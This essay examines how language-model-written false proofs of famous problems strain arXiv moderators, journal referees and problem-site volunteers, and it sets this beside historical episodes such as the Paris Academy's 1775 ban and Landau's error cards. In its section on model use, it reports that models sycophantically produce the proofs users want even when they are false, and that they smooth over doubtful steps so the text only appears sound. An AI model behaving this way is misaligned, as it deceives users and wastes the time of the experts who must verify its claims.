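# Machine-written false proofs of open problems and the experts who must check them

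## Open problems, proofs and the people who check them

An open problem is a precisely stated question that has no accepted answer yet. In mathematics, many open problems are conjectures, statements that some mathematicians believe but no one has proved or refuted. Amateurs and professionals have long sent in solutions, many of them mistaken, and journals, online archives and individual professors have had to sort them. With a language model, a person with no training can now produce, in minutes, a text that looks like a research paper solving a famous problem. Most readers could once safely ignore such a text, but doing so is less safe now that AI has settled several famous problems, as it did in 2026.

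The Jacobian conjecture shows how exactly an open problem has to be stated. It concerns a map F that turns n complex numbers into n complex numbers, with each output a polynomial in the inputs. The Jacobian determinant, computed from the partial derivatives of F, measures how F stretches or squashes space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a non-zero constant, then F has an inverse that is also polynomial, as the mathematician Terence Tao stated it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The one-dimensional case takes only school algebra, because a polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant a must be ax + b, and subtracting b and dividing by a undoes it. In higher dimensions the condition still lets one undo F near any given point, but F might send two distant points to the same place, and then it would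 have no inverse. Ludwig Kraus posed the two-dimensional case in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Their wording fixed in advance that an answer had to be either a proof covering every such map or a counterexample, a single map that meets the condition but has no polynomial inverse.

### What makes an argument a proof

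In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, a study based on interviews with journal editors, Greiffenhagen (2023) describes published proofs as arguments that mathematicians write to persuade other mathematicians. This differs from the textbook picture of a proof as a chain of statements, each of which follows from axioms or earlier statements. Authors deliberately leave out routine steps because a proof with every step would be too long to take in. When authors write "it is easy to see", readers have to fill in the reasoning themselves, and they differ a good deal in what they find easy.

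Philosophers disagree about what makes such an abridged text correct. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) uses the name "Standard View" for the position that an informal proof is correct insofar as it indicates that someone could produce a fully explicit version in a formal system. Opponents reply that a string of formal inferences does not capture a proof's meaning and method. The dispute used to matter little in practice because hardly anyone wrote out the explicit version, but software now helps with this. Translating a statement or proof into a formal language is called formalization, and a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof written in that language. The working standard for an argument in ordinary prose is looser. The argument must establish the claim in every case, and a competent reader must be able to fill in whatever it omits.

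Some gaps in a proof are acceptable. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) distinguishes three kinds: steps the author worked through but left out, steps the author never fully verified, and steps where the conclusion does not follow. Mathematicians usually tolerate the first kind and sometimes the second, but the third, an inferential gap, is always a mistake. Under the test in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a gap is critical if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader cannot supply it by standard methods. An appeal to a symmetry that does not hold would be critical, as would an induction with no base case, but a misprint would not.

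A pseudo-proof is a text that has the form of a proof but does not establish its claim, whatever the author's intent. The term covers both an expert's mistake and a chatbot's invention, and the claim itself may be true or false. Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument for the four-colour theorem failed, for example, although the theorem is true. The eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner each published a claimed proof of the Jacobian conjecture that contained a subtle error.

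Unlike a pseudo-proof, an honest partial result claims only part of the problem and proves that part. Long before anyone settled the Jacobian conjecture, mathematicians had shown that it holds under various restrictions, for instance in two dimensions for polynomials of degree up to 100. Such a result becomes a pseudo-proof only when somebody presents it as a proof of the whole conjecture. A failed proof can also contain sound pieces. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about a question on an optimization method, which had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs, but the steps before the error were often correct and useful. Ryu checked each attempt, fed the good parts back to the model and had a real proof after some days.

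A heuristic argument gives a reason to believe something without proving it. For example, near a large number n, about one number in log n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(log n)². These probabilities add up to infinity, which suggests that infinitely many such pairs exist. But the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes that differ by 1, and the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Mathematicians routinely use heuristics to decide what to try to prove. A heuristic argument becomes a pseudo-proof when it is presented as a proof, for example by ending with "this completes the proof".

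A proof with a repairable gap is the hardest kind to distinguish from a pseudo-proof. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, to worldwide publicity. One of the referees, Nick Katz, emailed him a stream of questions, which Wiles could answer until one exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the material. The repair took about another year. Unlike a pseudo-proof, the argument could be saved, but nobody could be sure of that until Wiles had saved it. By contrast, when Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded that one step in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about how addition and multiplication interact, had no valid justification, Mochizuki rejected the criticism. Greiffenhagen also heard of papers that specialists doubted for a long time without being able to point to an error.

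### From posting to acceptance

A claimed result usually appears first on a preprint server, a public archive that posts papers after light screening and without peer review. The main one for mathematics is arXiv. The people who decide what such a server accepts are gatekeepers, as are journal editors, referees, and the people who run forums and lists of problems. At arXiv, volunteers with expertise in the subject do the screening, which is called moderation. They check quickly that a paper is in the right category and would plausibly interest professional researchers. If they see no problem, they do nothing and the paper is posted, according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*. Moderation therefore certifies only form, scope and scholarly interest, although outsiders often take a posting to mean that the theorem is true. A small paid staff supports the volunteers, and one of arXiv's leaders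 told Scientific American, well before the present pressures, that the operation had been short of people and money for years.

An author who wants more than a posting submits the paper to a journal, where an editor arranges refereeing, an expert reading meant to judge both correctness and worth. According to a companion article by Greiffenhagen (2023), top journals first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result matters, and ask someone to check it only if that opinion is favourable. Checking comes second because it can take weeks and sometimes only a handful of people can follow the details. Most editors are content with one report because a second would duplicate so much work.

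Official guidelines ask only that the referee be reasonably convinced that a paper is correct before recommending it. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed did not regard publication as a guarantee of correctness, and one said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". They held the author chiefly responsible for correctness. One put the author's share of the responsibility at 100 per cent and the referee's at 85, knowing that the total exceeded 100.

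Acceptance comes later, and no single person decides it. Other mathematicians use the result, and errors tend to surface when somebody, often the original author, tries to build on it. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes a chain of steps from finding a proof through verifying it, explaining it and having colleagues absorb it, to including it in textbooks. Editors and referees do the middle steps voluntarily and largely without credit, using hours that would otherwise go into research.

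Tao would withhold publication from any result whose authors cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even when a computer has verified the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London is more relaxed. He says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that some papers already have twenty authors who each understand one part, and mathematicians manage. Both positions assume that somebody has already shown the proof is correct. Many claims now go to places where nobody is responsible for checking them, such as a professor's inbox or a website that collects problems. Tao reports that a substantial number of AI-written proofs on the site for Paul Erdős's problems have found no expert willing to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them admit that they are not qualified to judge.

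### Good writing as a sign of good work

Gatekeepers have never had time to read everything closely, so they relied on signs such as correct typesetting, the right vocabulary, a sensible bibliography and forty coherent pages. These took a lot of work to produce, and anyone who could manage them had usually spent years in the subject, learning why the obvious approaches fail. The signs were hard to fake, though they were weak evidence about any particular step of the argument. The first sign in Aaronson's 2008 blog post, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, is that the authors do not use TeX, the mathematicians' standard typesetting system. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also have been a terrible mathematical writer, with the emphasis in the wrong places, but that "AI has broken that signal."

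Language models now make it easy to produce a paper that looks competent. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, saw this while hiking with his son, who asked a model on his phone how to publicize a new theory of the universe. According to Singh (2025), who interviewed Ginsparg, the model took under five minutes to produce an abstract, a typeset paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv, including advice to register with an institutional email address. The paper had no technical content. Moderators used to rely on what Ginsparg calls the "one look" approximation to peer review, a glance that showed whether the author knew the field. In a machine-written paper, the abstract and any single paragraph may look reasonable, and readers find the fault only when they try to follow the logic from one step to the next.

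Tao points to a subtler loss, that of the clues that help readers see where to slow down. When a human author struggles with a step, the struggle shows in the text, perhaps as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. Language models tend to remove these traces, so doubtful steps read as easily as routine ones. Tao attributes this to the models being optimized for answers that look satisfactory rather than answers that are.

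The way people use the models makes matters worse. Someone who asks for a proof of a famous conjecture wants a proof, and models tend to go along with what the user says or wants even when it is false, a tendency called sycophancy. Ginsparg mentioned to Singh a man who spent three weeks certain that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. The alternative is abstention, in which the model reports that it has no solution and offers no proof. More ambitious users run a model inside a harness, code that calls it many times to generate, criticise and revise an answer. This revision can remove real errors, but it may remove only those that are easy to notice.

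A gatekeeper can probably learn almost nothing about a paper's quality from its fluency. Ginsparg suspects that polish, once a good sign, might now count against a paper, but that goes too far as a general rule. Plenty of honest authors use a model to tidy their English, and correct machine proofs can be polished too. Ravi Vakil of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that a proof from a Google system, which he and his colleagues could follow line by line, was elegant, correct and beautifully written.

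### Famous problems that AI has settled

If every machine-written solution of a famous problem were wrong, none of this would matter much, because gatekeepers could reject the papers by title alone. For a long time that was a sound habit. Tao remarks that every mathematician with a public email address knows the steady stream of purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a post on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Alpöge had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5. It is a polynomial map in three dimensions whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends several points to the same place and so has no inverse. The conjecture therefore fails in every dimension from three upwards, but the counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case. Any earlier "proof" for all dimensions must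 have contained an error that could not be fixed.

On 8 September OpenAI announced its resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Weinreich (2026) records the date and the ensuing upheaval among mathematicians in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, an essay that argues for total opposition to AI in the field. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says, in one equivalent form, that the number of primes up to x differs from a known smooth estimate by at most a constant times √x · log x. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the community usually needs months to check a result of this importance. This one was a formal proof in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities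 certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human understanding of the proof has come more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), leaves the central inequality unproved, reducing it to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proving none of them outright.

So a famous problem's name in the title is no longer enough reason to reject a paper, and the gatekeeper has to sort true claims from false ones. The Jacobian and Riemann results were unusually easy to check. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can verify the Jacobian counterexample by hand, and a proof assistant could check the Riemann proof, so nobody had to trust its author. But most claims arrive as pages of ordinary prose, which a person must read or pass to an AI reviewer (a language model,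 or a system built on one, that looks for errors in such proofs). The sender's standing isn't much help in judging a claim either. Monash Lens's list of the year's successes includes a proof of Erdős problem 1196 from Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur working with a language model.

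## How false proofs were handled before language models

### The Paris Academy stops reading

In the eighteenth century, learned societies were already looking for ways to avoid reading false proofs. The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris received more than 300 memoirs on squaring the circle between 1686 and 1775, according to *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005), a study based on the Academy's manuscript records. Squaring the circle means constructing, with straightedge and compass alone, a square whose area exactly equals that of a given circle. A circle of radius 1 needs a square of side √π, and many authors simply announced an exact value for π. The memoirs came from priests, soldiers, merchants and a Lyon doctor. The doctor promised a fortune to anyone who could prove him wrong, and a court made him pay after somebody did.

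At first the Academy handled these memoirs like any others, appointing members to examine each one and write a report for the minutes. As the numbers grew after 1740, it usually appointed only one examiner, where a learned subject might get four or five, and it left some letters unanswered. One examiner, François Nicole, calculated tables of polygons drawn inside and around a circle. The circle's circumference must lie between their perimeters, so an examiner could reject any value of π outside these limits without reading the argument behind it. This test could not reject a correct value, but it only worked on claims that ended in a number, and it did not end the correspondence. An author named Clerget offered a fraction that agrees with π to seven decimal places. Nicole showed that it was too large, because a polygon of 24,576 sides drawn around the circle had a smaller perimeter. Clerget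 replied in print that the table must be wrong and that Nicole was acting as both judge and party.

Patient explanation didn't work any better. Between 1742 and 1745 the mathematician Jean d'Alembert wrote six reports on ten successive memoirs by the same monk, all of which contained the same error. He seems to have concluded that explaining was pointless, and in 1746 he wrote on another author's manuscript only that it was worthless. Some colleagues still hoped to educate the circle squarers, and one of them, Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, wrote almost all the reports for more than ten years. In 1775 Jeaurat took over an astronomical almanac and had much less time for reports. On 3 May of that year the Academy considered a memoir by a valet of the duke of Orléans, who defined the square root of a number as one eighth of it. At that meeting the members voted to stop receiving or examining any memoir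 on squaring the circle, trisecting the angle or perpetual motion machines.

The new rule depended only on a memoir's subject, so a clerk could apply it without taking any of the examiners' time. But nobody had yet proved that squaring the circle was impossible. The Academy's published reasons were mostly practical: seventy years of useless criticism, a false rumour that governments had promised a reward, and the harm the obsession did to families. Its one mathematical reason was that James Gregory and Isaac Newton had proved a related but more general problem impossible. In 1701 the Academy had remarked that geometers would long ago have declared squaring the circle hopeless if they could settle for strong likelihood.

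The decision also lost the Academy some goodwill. The journalist Simon Linguet compared the Academy to a synod that refuses to answer its clergy's difficulties. Another author took three academicians to court over 150,000 livres that he believed a rich magistrate had left for the solution. But the magistrate's will had endowed prizes for other subjects, including finding longitude at sea. The memoirs did not stop entirely, since Jacob found that a man asked for the imaginary prize in 1785.

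### Impossible problems and open problems

The Academy had guessed right. *Le mouvement dans la géométrie grecque* dates the decisive step to 1837, when Pierre Wantzel tied construction with straightedge and compass to algebra. Starting from a unit length, one can construct a length only if it is a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients and the lowest possible degree of such a polynomial is a power of two. Trisecting an angle of 60° would mean constructing x = cos 20°, which is a root of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0 because cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. That cubic has no rational root, so the lowest possible degree is three, which is not a power of two. In 1882 Ferdinand Lindemann showed that squaring the circle is also impossible, by proving that π is not a root of any polynomial with rational coefficients.

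Since mathematicians proved that no method can trisect every angle with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, it has been safe to reject claims of such a method unread, provided the sender really claims to use only those tools. The Greeks could trisect any angle exactly by marking the ruler, and a paper about that method may be correct.

An editor can't safely reject every claimed solution to an open problem without checking it. A rule against all papers on the Jacobian conjecture would have looked sensible for decades, but it would have excluded the counterexample of July 2026. Today an editor can safely reject any claimed proof of the full conjecture, but not one that covers only two dimensions. Once a conjecture has been proved, an editor can decline another proof as uninteresting, but can't assume that it contains a mistake.

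### De Morgan's library

Unlike the Academy, Augustus De Morgan, a mathematician in Victorian London, read such work. In 1863 he told a correspondent that he was about to start a series in *The Athenæum*, a magazine for which he reviewed books, on the circle-squarers and "universe-builders" in his library. He expected to cover about 200 works, according to Adrian Rice's chapter on the series, *De Morgan's A Budget of Paradoxes*. The collected pieces appeared in 1872, a year after De Morgan's death, as the 500-page *A Budget of Paradoxes*.

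De Morgan called his subjects paradoxers, meaning people whose views departed from general opinion, and he allowed that some of them were rational. He judged whether a paradoxer was talking sense by whether the person had first learned what others had done and how they had done it, not by the opinion itself. This is a much better test than judging a memoir by its subject, because it leaves room for a well-prepared outsider, but it takes a reader as learned as De Morgan to apply it.

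The *Budget* probably saved other people more time than it saved De Morgan. An editor who received a familiar kind of circle squaring could look up what had happened to the last one. But the book also gave many of the people it criticized the publicity they wanted. James Smith, a Liverpool merchant who insisted that π was exactly 3⅛, kept up a long public quarrel with De Morgan. Archimedes had already shown that π is greater than 3 10/71, which rules out Smith's value.

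### A prize for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. It was still unproved in 1908, when the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen offered 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl in his will, for a proof. Under the rules printed in *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), the society would consider only work already published in a periodical or on sale as a book. Entrants had to send five printed copies, and the society would wait at least two years after publication before paying, so that mathematicians everywhere could object.

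These rules made editors and publishers the first readers of a proof and left later checking to the whole profession. They relied on publication being difficult, but anyone willing to pay a printer could publish a proof. More than a thousand false proofs appeared between 1908 and 1912. One German journal for schoolteachers opened a section for them and had printed over 111 acknowledged failures by 1911.

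The society still registered 621 "solutions" in the first year, according to F. Schlichting, an assistant at Göttingen who answered the submissions in 1974. In a letter that Paulo Ribenboim printed in *The Early History of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Schlichting dated that year 1907–1908, although the competition opened only on 27 June 1908. Times Higher Education also reports over 620 within a year of the announcement. Nobody had counted the total, but the correspondence took up about three metres of shelving. Mathematical periodicals soon refused to carry the yearly notice of the prize because it brought them so many letters.

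Edmund Landau, who headed mathematics at Göttingen from 1909, had to deal with dozens of attempted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem a month. According to Simon Singh's book *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Landau had hundreds of cards printed to thank senders and tell them that their first mistake invalidated the proof, with blanks for its page and line. He gave a student a card with each new manuscript, and the student had to fill in the blanks.

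Landau's card worked because a proof fails if any necessary step fails, so the student could stop at the first error. The sender got a specific objection that anyone could check, which the Paris Academy no longer offered. Someone still had to find the error, and the method relied on most entries being elementary enough for a student. The card also did not distinguish a hopeless argument from one with a repairable gap, such as the first version of Andrew Wiles's proof.

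By Schlichting's time, the academy's secretary was sorting the post into two piles by appearance alone. The secretary sent complete nonsense straight back and passed whatever looked like mathematics to the assistant, who answered three or four letters a month. Most of the letters used little beyond school mathematics, but Schlichting warned that they could still be very hard to follow.

Some claims were much easier to check. In the 1930s a man named Krieger announced a counterexample to the theorem, 1,324ⁿ + 731ⁿ = 1,961ⁿ, but would say only that n was below 20. Time described how a newspaper reporter refuted it. Every power of 1,324 ends in 4 or 6, and every power of 731 or 1,961 ends in 1, so the left side ends in 5 or 7 and the right side in 1, whatever n is. As with Nicole's tables, the reporter did not need to know how Krieger had arrived at the answer.

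The prize also did some good. Several serious number theorists took up the problem after the announcement, and the fund paid Arthur Wieferich 100 marks for a real partial result. Wiles collected the prize in 1997, two years after finishing his proof. It was then worth about 75,000 Deutschmarks, according to MacTutor's *27th June*. Simon Singh reported in *The Wolfskehl Prize* that Göttingen continued to receive one or two letters a week, because amateurs now wanted to find the short proof that Fermat said he had.

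### Dudley and the trisectors

Underwood Dudley, a mathematician at DePauw University in Indiana, collected angle trisections for years and published them in *A Budget of Trisections* (1987). He knew from Wantzel's theorem that every one of them was wrong, so he could skip the argument and calculate the angle each construction actually produced. Some were very close to a third of the original angle. A trisector who receives a table of the errors learns how accurate the construction is, and the person replying avoids a debate about whether trisection is possible.

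This works only because the problem is impossible. Dudley's *Mathematical Cranks* (1992) also covered other topics, including attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then still open. There he had to rely more on the authors' habits: years of solitary work, little grasp of what mathematicians mean by "impossible", and a conviction that the experts were hiding something. Such portraits help a professor decide whether to begin a correspondence, but they are less useful for deciding whether a theorem is true. They can also cause offence. One author whom the book described as a crank sued for defamation, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1996.

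### Online archives and checklists

The internet let people circulate proofs without paying to print them. In 2004, arXiv introduced endorsement, which required a newcomer to a subject to find an established author in that subject who would vouch for the submission. The endorser only had to judge whether the paper belonged in the field, not verify the result. This saved moderators from screening every newcomer themselves. But the system depended on knowing an established author or having an affiliation that arXiv recognized, so it was hardest on capable people who had neither. arXiv has since added further limits.

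Instead of rejecting a paper, arXiv moderators could also place it in the General Mathematics category. The category is officially for material of general interest that fits nowhere else, but in practice many short proofs of famous conjectures end up there. A paper in that category is public and dated, but it does not appear in the daily list that number theorists read, so a correct proof may go unnoticed for a long time.

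Philip Gibbs, a physicist who objected to arXiv's screening, founded viXra in 2009 as an archive that would take almost anything. Authors rejected by arXiv could post their papers there. Many professionals ignore whatever appears on viXra, which saves them time but means they judge papers by where they were posted.

Gerhard Woeginger, a theoretical computer scientist, kept a public list of papers claiming to settle a single problem, P versus NP. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. The list eventually ran to more than a hundred papers. Many claimed that P equals NP and many that it does not, so dozens had to be wrong. A referee could use the list to see how often such claims had failed before, but a paper's inclusion did not show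 that its proof was wrong.

The checklists relied on the text itself. In 1992 the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote a half-joking "crackpot index" for new theories in physics. An author starts with a credit of five points and collects penalties, such as five points for each word in capital letters, ten for each new term used without a proper definition, and forty for a comparison with Galileo. The index takes a minute to apply, but it measures tone more than content, and an author who has been ignored for years may well write bitterly about a correct idea.

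Aaronson wrote his ten signs after several people asked him about a preprint on graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding quickly whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He replied that reading all such papers would leave no time for anything else. Three commenters on his blog thought the paper looked good, but its author then retracted it. The computer scientist László Babai later disputed details of Aaronson's account.

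Aaronson wanted to judge papers by their text because judging by the author's name leads to elitism. He estimated that the first sign, not using TeX, caught at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs. He knew of two exceptions, the quantum computing pioneers David Deutsch and Lov Grover, and a commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes. Several of the other signs concern the mathematics. The authors may not understand the question, or their method may prove something stronger that is known to be false, or it may conflict with a known impossibility result that they never mention. These signs are better evidence than the typesetting, but only a reader who knows the field will see them.

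### Two claims from established researchers

On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, sent a group of experts a manuscript of about a hundred pages in which he claimed to prove that P does not equal NP. Deolalikar knew the literature and had typeset the manuscript in TeX, and Stephen Cook, who had formulated the problem, thought the claim relatively serious. Computer scientists and mathematicians, including Terence Tao, examined the paper in detail on blogs and a shared wiki and found flaws in the argument.

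Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010) summarized two faults that experts found in Deolalikar's claimed proof. One concerned k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving k variables. For random lists of a certain density, the solutions fall into widely separated clusters, and Deolalikar argued from this structure that no fast method could find them. Ryan Williams objected that the structure of the solutions alone could not separate k-SAT from much easier problems. The related problem XORSAT has similar clusters, yet a computer can solve it quickly with the elimination method taught for linear equations. Deolalikar's argument might therefore also imply that XORSAT is hard, which is false.

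Neil Immerman found the other fault in the part that used finite model theory, which describes classes of computation by the logical formulas that can express them. Deolalikar's formulas covered only some fast computations, so even a sound conclusion about them would have left P versus NP open. Immerman's objections were public by 12 August, less than a week after the manuscript went out. According to *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011), Deolalikar had revised the proof by the middle of 2011 but had not released a new draft.

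That speed was impressive, but it required some of the best people in the field to work on one paper, and they could hardly have done so every week. When Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn claimed the same result in 2017, Aaronson offered to bet $200,000 that the proof would fail and asked people to stop asking him about it, according to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*. The bet showed the public how unlikely Aaronson thought the claim was, but somebody still had to find the mistake. A forum user wrote to Alexander Razborov, whose earlier work Blum had built on, and Razborov pointed to a conflict between that work and Blum's proof. Blum withdrew the paper before the end of the month.

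Michael Atiyah, a winner of both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, was one of the most eminent mathematicians of his time. On 24 September 2018, aged 89, he told an audience in Heidelberg that he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The five-page written version depended on what he called the Todd function. He left its definition to a second manuscript, about a constant in physics, but readers could not find a function there with the properties he needed. The argument also used so little about the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the hypothesis, that it seemed to apply to many other functions. Specialists said publicly that day that they did not believe the proof. Atiyah died the following January.

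Alpöge's Lean proof, released in November 2026, has since shown that the hypothesis is true, so Atiyah's claim was right although his argument was a pseudo-proof. Anyone who judged the argument by his reputation would have been badly misled, whereas Baez's penalty for undefined terms would have flagged the Todd function immediately.

### What a language model changes

A language model removes that kind of clue. It sets a paper in TeX, supplies a bibliography, replaces home-made words with standard terms, and takes out the capital letters and the comparison with Galileo. Readers used to see at a glance that references were missing, but now they have to look up a full list of them to find out whether the works exist and support the claim. De Morgan asked whether the author had learned what others did, and that is now hard to tell from the page. Language models also remove the need for the years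 of labour that Dudley noticed in his correspondents, which had limited how many proofs one person could send.

The remaining signs are in the mathematics. Nicole's tables would still expose a false value of π, and checking last digits would still refute Krieger's claim. A method that also proves something false, as it seemed Deolalikar's might, is wrong however well the paper reads. A proof also fails if it proves a different statement from the one in the title. An argument with no new idea, or with tools that look too weak for the problem, still deserves suspicion, though not automatic rejection. But except for the few claims that can be settled by checking a number, a reader needs to know the subject to recognize these signs. For a paper that showed none of his ten warning signs, Aaronson suggested telling a graduate student to read it, which was reasonable advice when few wrong papers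 got that far.

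## Where machine-written claims arrive and what they cost to handle

Aaronson would have asked a graduate student to read a plausible paper, but there are now many such papers to read. Machine-written claims reach experts through preprint servers, journals, problem lists and email, and in 2026 AI companies also began to release them in bulk. Different people handle the claims in each case, and some can refuse the work more easily than others.

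### Preprint servers

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on the server's own blog. Submissions therefore took about eight years to double and then only two years to double again. The papers of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions. A cap on submissions per author began on 1 October, but that month still brought a record 42,152 papers, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported.

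The number of mathematics papers on arXiv has grown especially fast. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, counts 4,040 in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56 per cent in seven months. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that submissions in computer science, which includes arXiv's AI category, have multiplied by six, but does not make the starting date clear.

arXiv's moderators can handle such numbers only because they take most authors on trust. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explains in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, while newcomers face more scrutiny. Usually the moderator only skims the title and abstract, and often knows the authors. A smaller fraction of papers go on hold because they may be in the wrong category, out of scope or simply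 very strange. The early users were professional researchers who risked their reputations with every posting, so they had a reason to check their own work first. Someone outside the profession has much less to lose.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. This can delay other authors' papers for days or weeks.

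All these figures count papers good and bad, and arXiv's totals cover physics, biology and economics as well as mathematics. Nobody publishes a running count of false proofs, and arXiv could not easily produce one, since its moderators do not judge whether a theorem is true. The closest substitute is a measure of AI use. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution, which would be about 380 papers in a month if applied to Craven's total for August. That is a poor guide to the number of pseudo-proofs, because some of these papers are surely correct and others that used AI did not acknowledge it, but it does suggest how many papers now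 raise the question of whether an AI-assisted proof is correct.

### Journals

The same papers reach journals a few weeks later. Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, writes that commercial models became useful for mathematics around June 2026 and kept improving. By September, Craven could get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem with almost no effort. Craven thinks that journals cannot absorb even a 50 per cent increase in submissions, and that submissions in January 2027 could be more than double the January 2026 number.

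An arXiv moderator can let a paper through by doing nothing, but a journal editor has to find someone to read a paper before accepting it. Editors pick referees they know or search for people who have published in the area. Craven expects both methods to work less well. Editors will leave out acquaintances who produce papers by machine, because they won't trust them to judge other people's work, and a search may turn up someone who has published on a subject without understanding it. More requests will therefore go to the same experts, who will either take on too many or refuse more often.

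Refereeing also depends on an informal exchange, since mathematicians read other people's papers because they want somebody to read theirs. If every paper needs one report and every author writes one report for each paper they submit, the supply of reports keeps pace with the papers however many authors there are. But an author who uses a model to go from two papers a year to ten would have to referee five times as much, with no more time to do it. Craven asks why an AI company should send its results to journals at all. Young mathematicians need publications to get jobs, whereas a company gets more from a press release.

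A flawed machine-assisted paper has already passed peer review in theoretical physics. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit describes an article in Physics Letters B that its author, Steve Hsu, says grew out of original work by GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to realize that it was nonsense. One reader of Woit's blog said the flaw was that the paper set out to show one thing but used criteria for another. Oppenheim says the volume of papers is already noticeably higher, and he expects more of them to pass peer review because they look technically correct.

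Woit is more pessimistic. He believes the field had no working way to filter out worthless papers even before AI. A commenter who had used the model for months thought "nonsense" too harsh and hoped the flood of papers would shame journals into refusing routine speculation. This was only one paper, and it did not claim to prove a famous conjecture. Still, Oppenheim needed some time to see the problem even though he was looking for one, and a busy referee would be more likely to miss it. Another commenter claimed to have received an AI-written referee report from a large publisher. If true, at least one journal is already cutting back on human reviewers.

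### Problem lists, forums and inboxes

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Paul Erdős's problems on a website in 2023, mainly for personal use. He added a comment section in August 2025, and for a while it worked very well. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted partial progress on one problem that autumn. Terence Tao replied that the argument had a flaw, but after a rapid exchange of comments he agreed that it was correct. Van Doorn had worked out the argument without AI and could defend each step.

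Machine-written solutions began to arrive that winter. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first time a model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. Even a sound proof can take up other people's time, because somebody has to check whether the problem was still open.

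Bloom worries more about people who cannot tell whether their proof is sound. They ask a model to write a proof, check it and turn it into a paper, and the text gets longer at each stage. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that the site now gets many more papers of 100 to 200 pages, and that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." Such a paper may be right, but its author cannot answer questions about it, so a reader who gets stuck can only ask a chatbot.

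Price works in much the same way, repeatedly giving each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticize until the result looks workable, and readily admits to not knowing enough mathematics to verify it. The difference is that Price and Barreto then look for mathematicians who are able and willing to check the result, and several of their solutions have held up. This also takes experts' time, but they have agreed to give it. Volunteers can also leave. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős site to do other work, so the site has lost one of its best readers.

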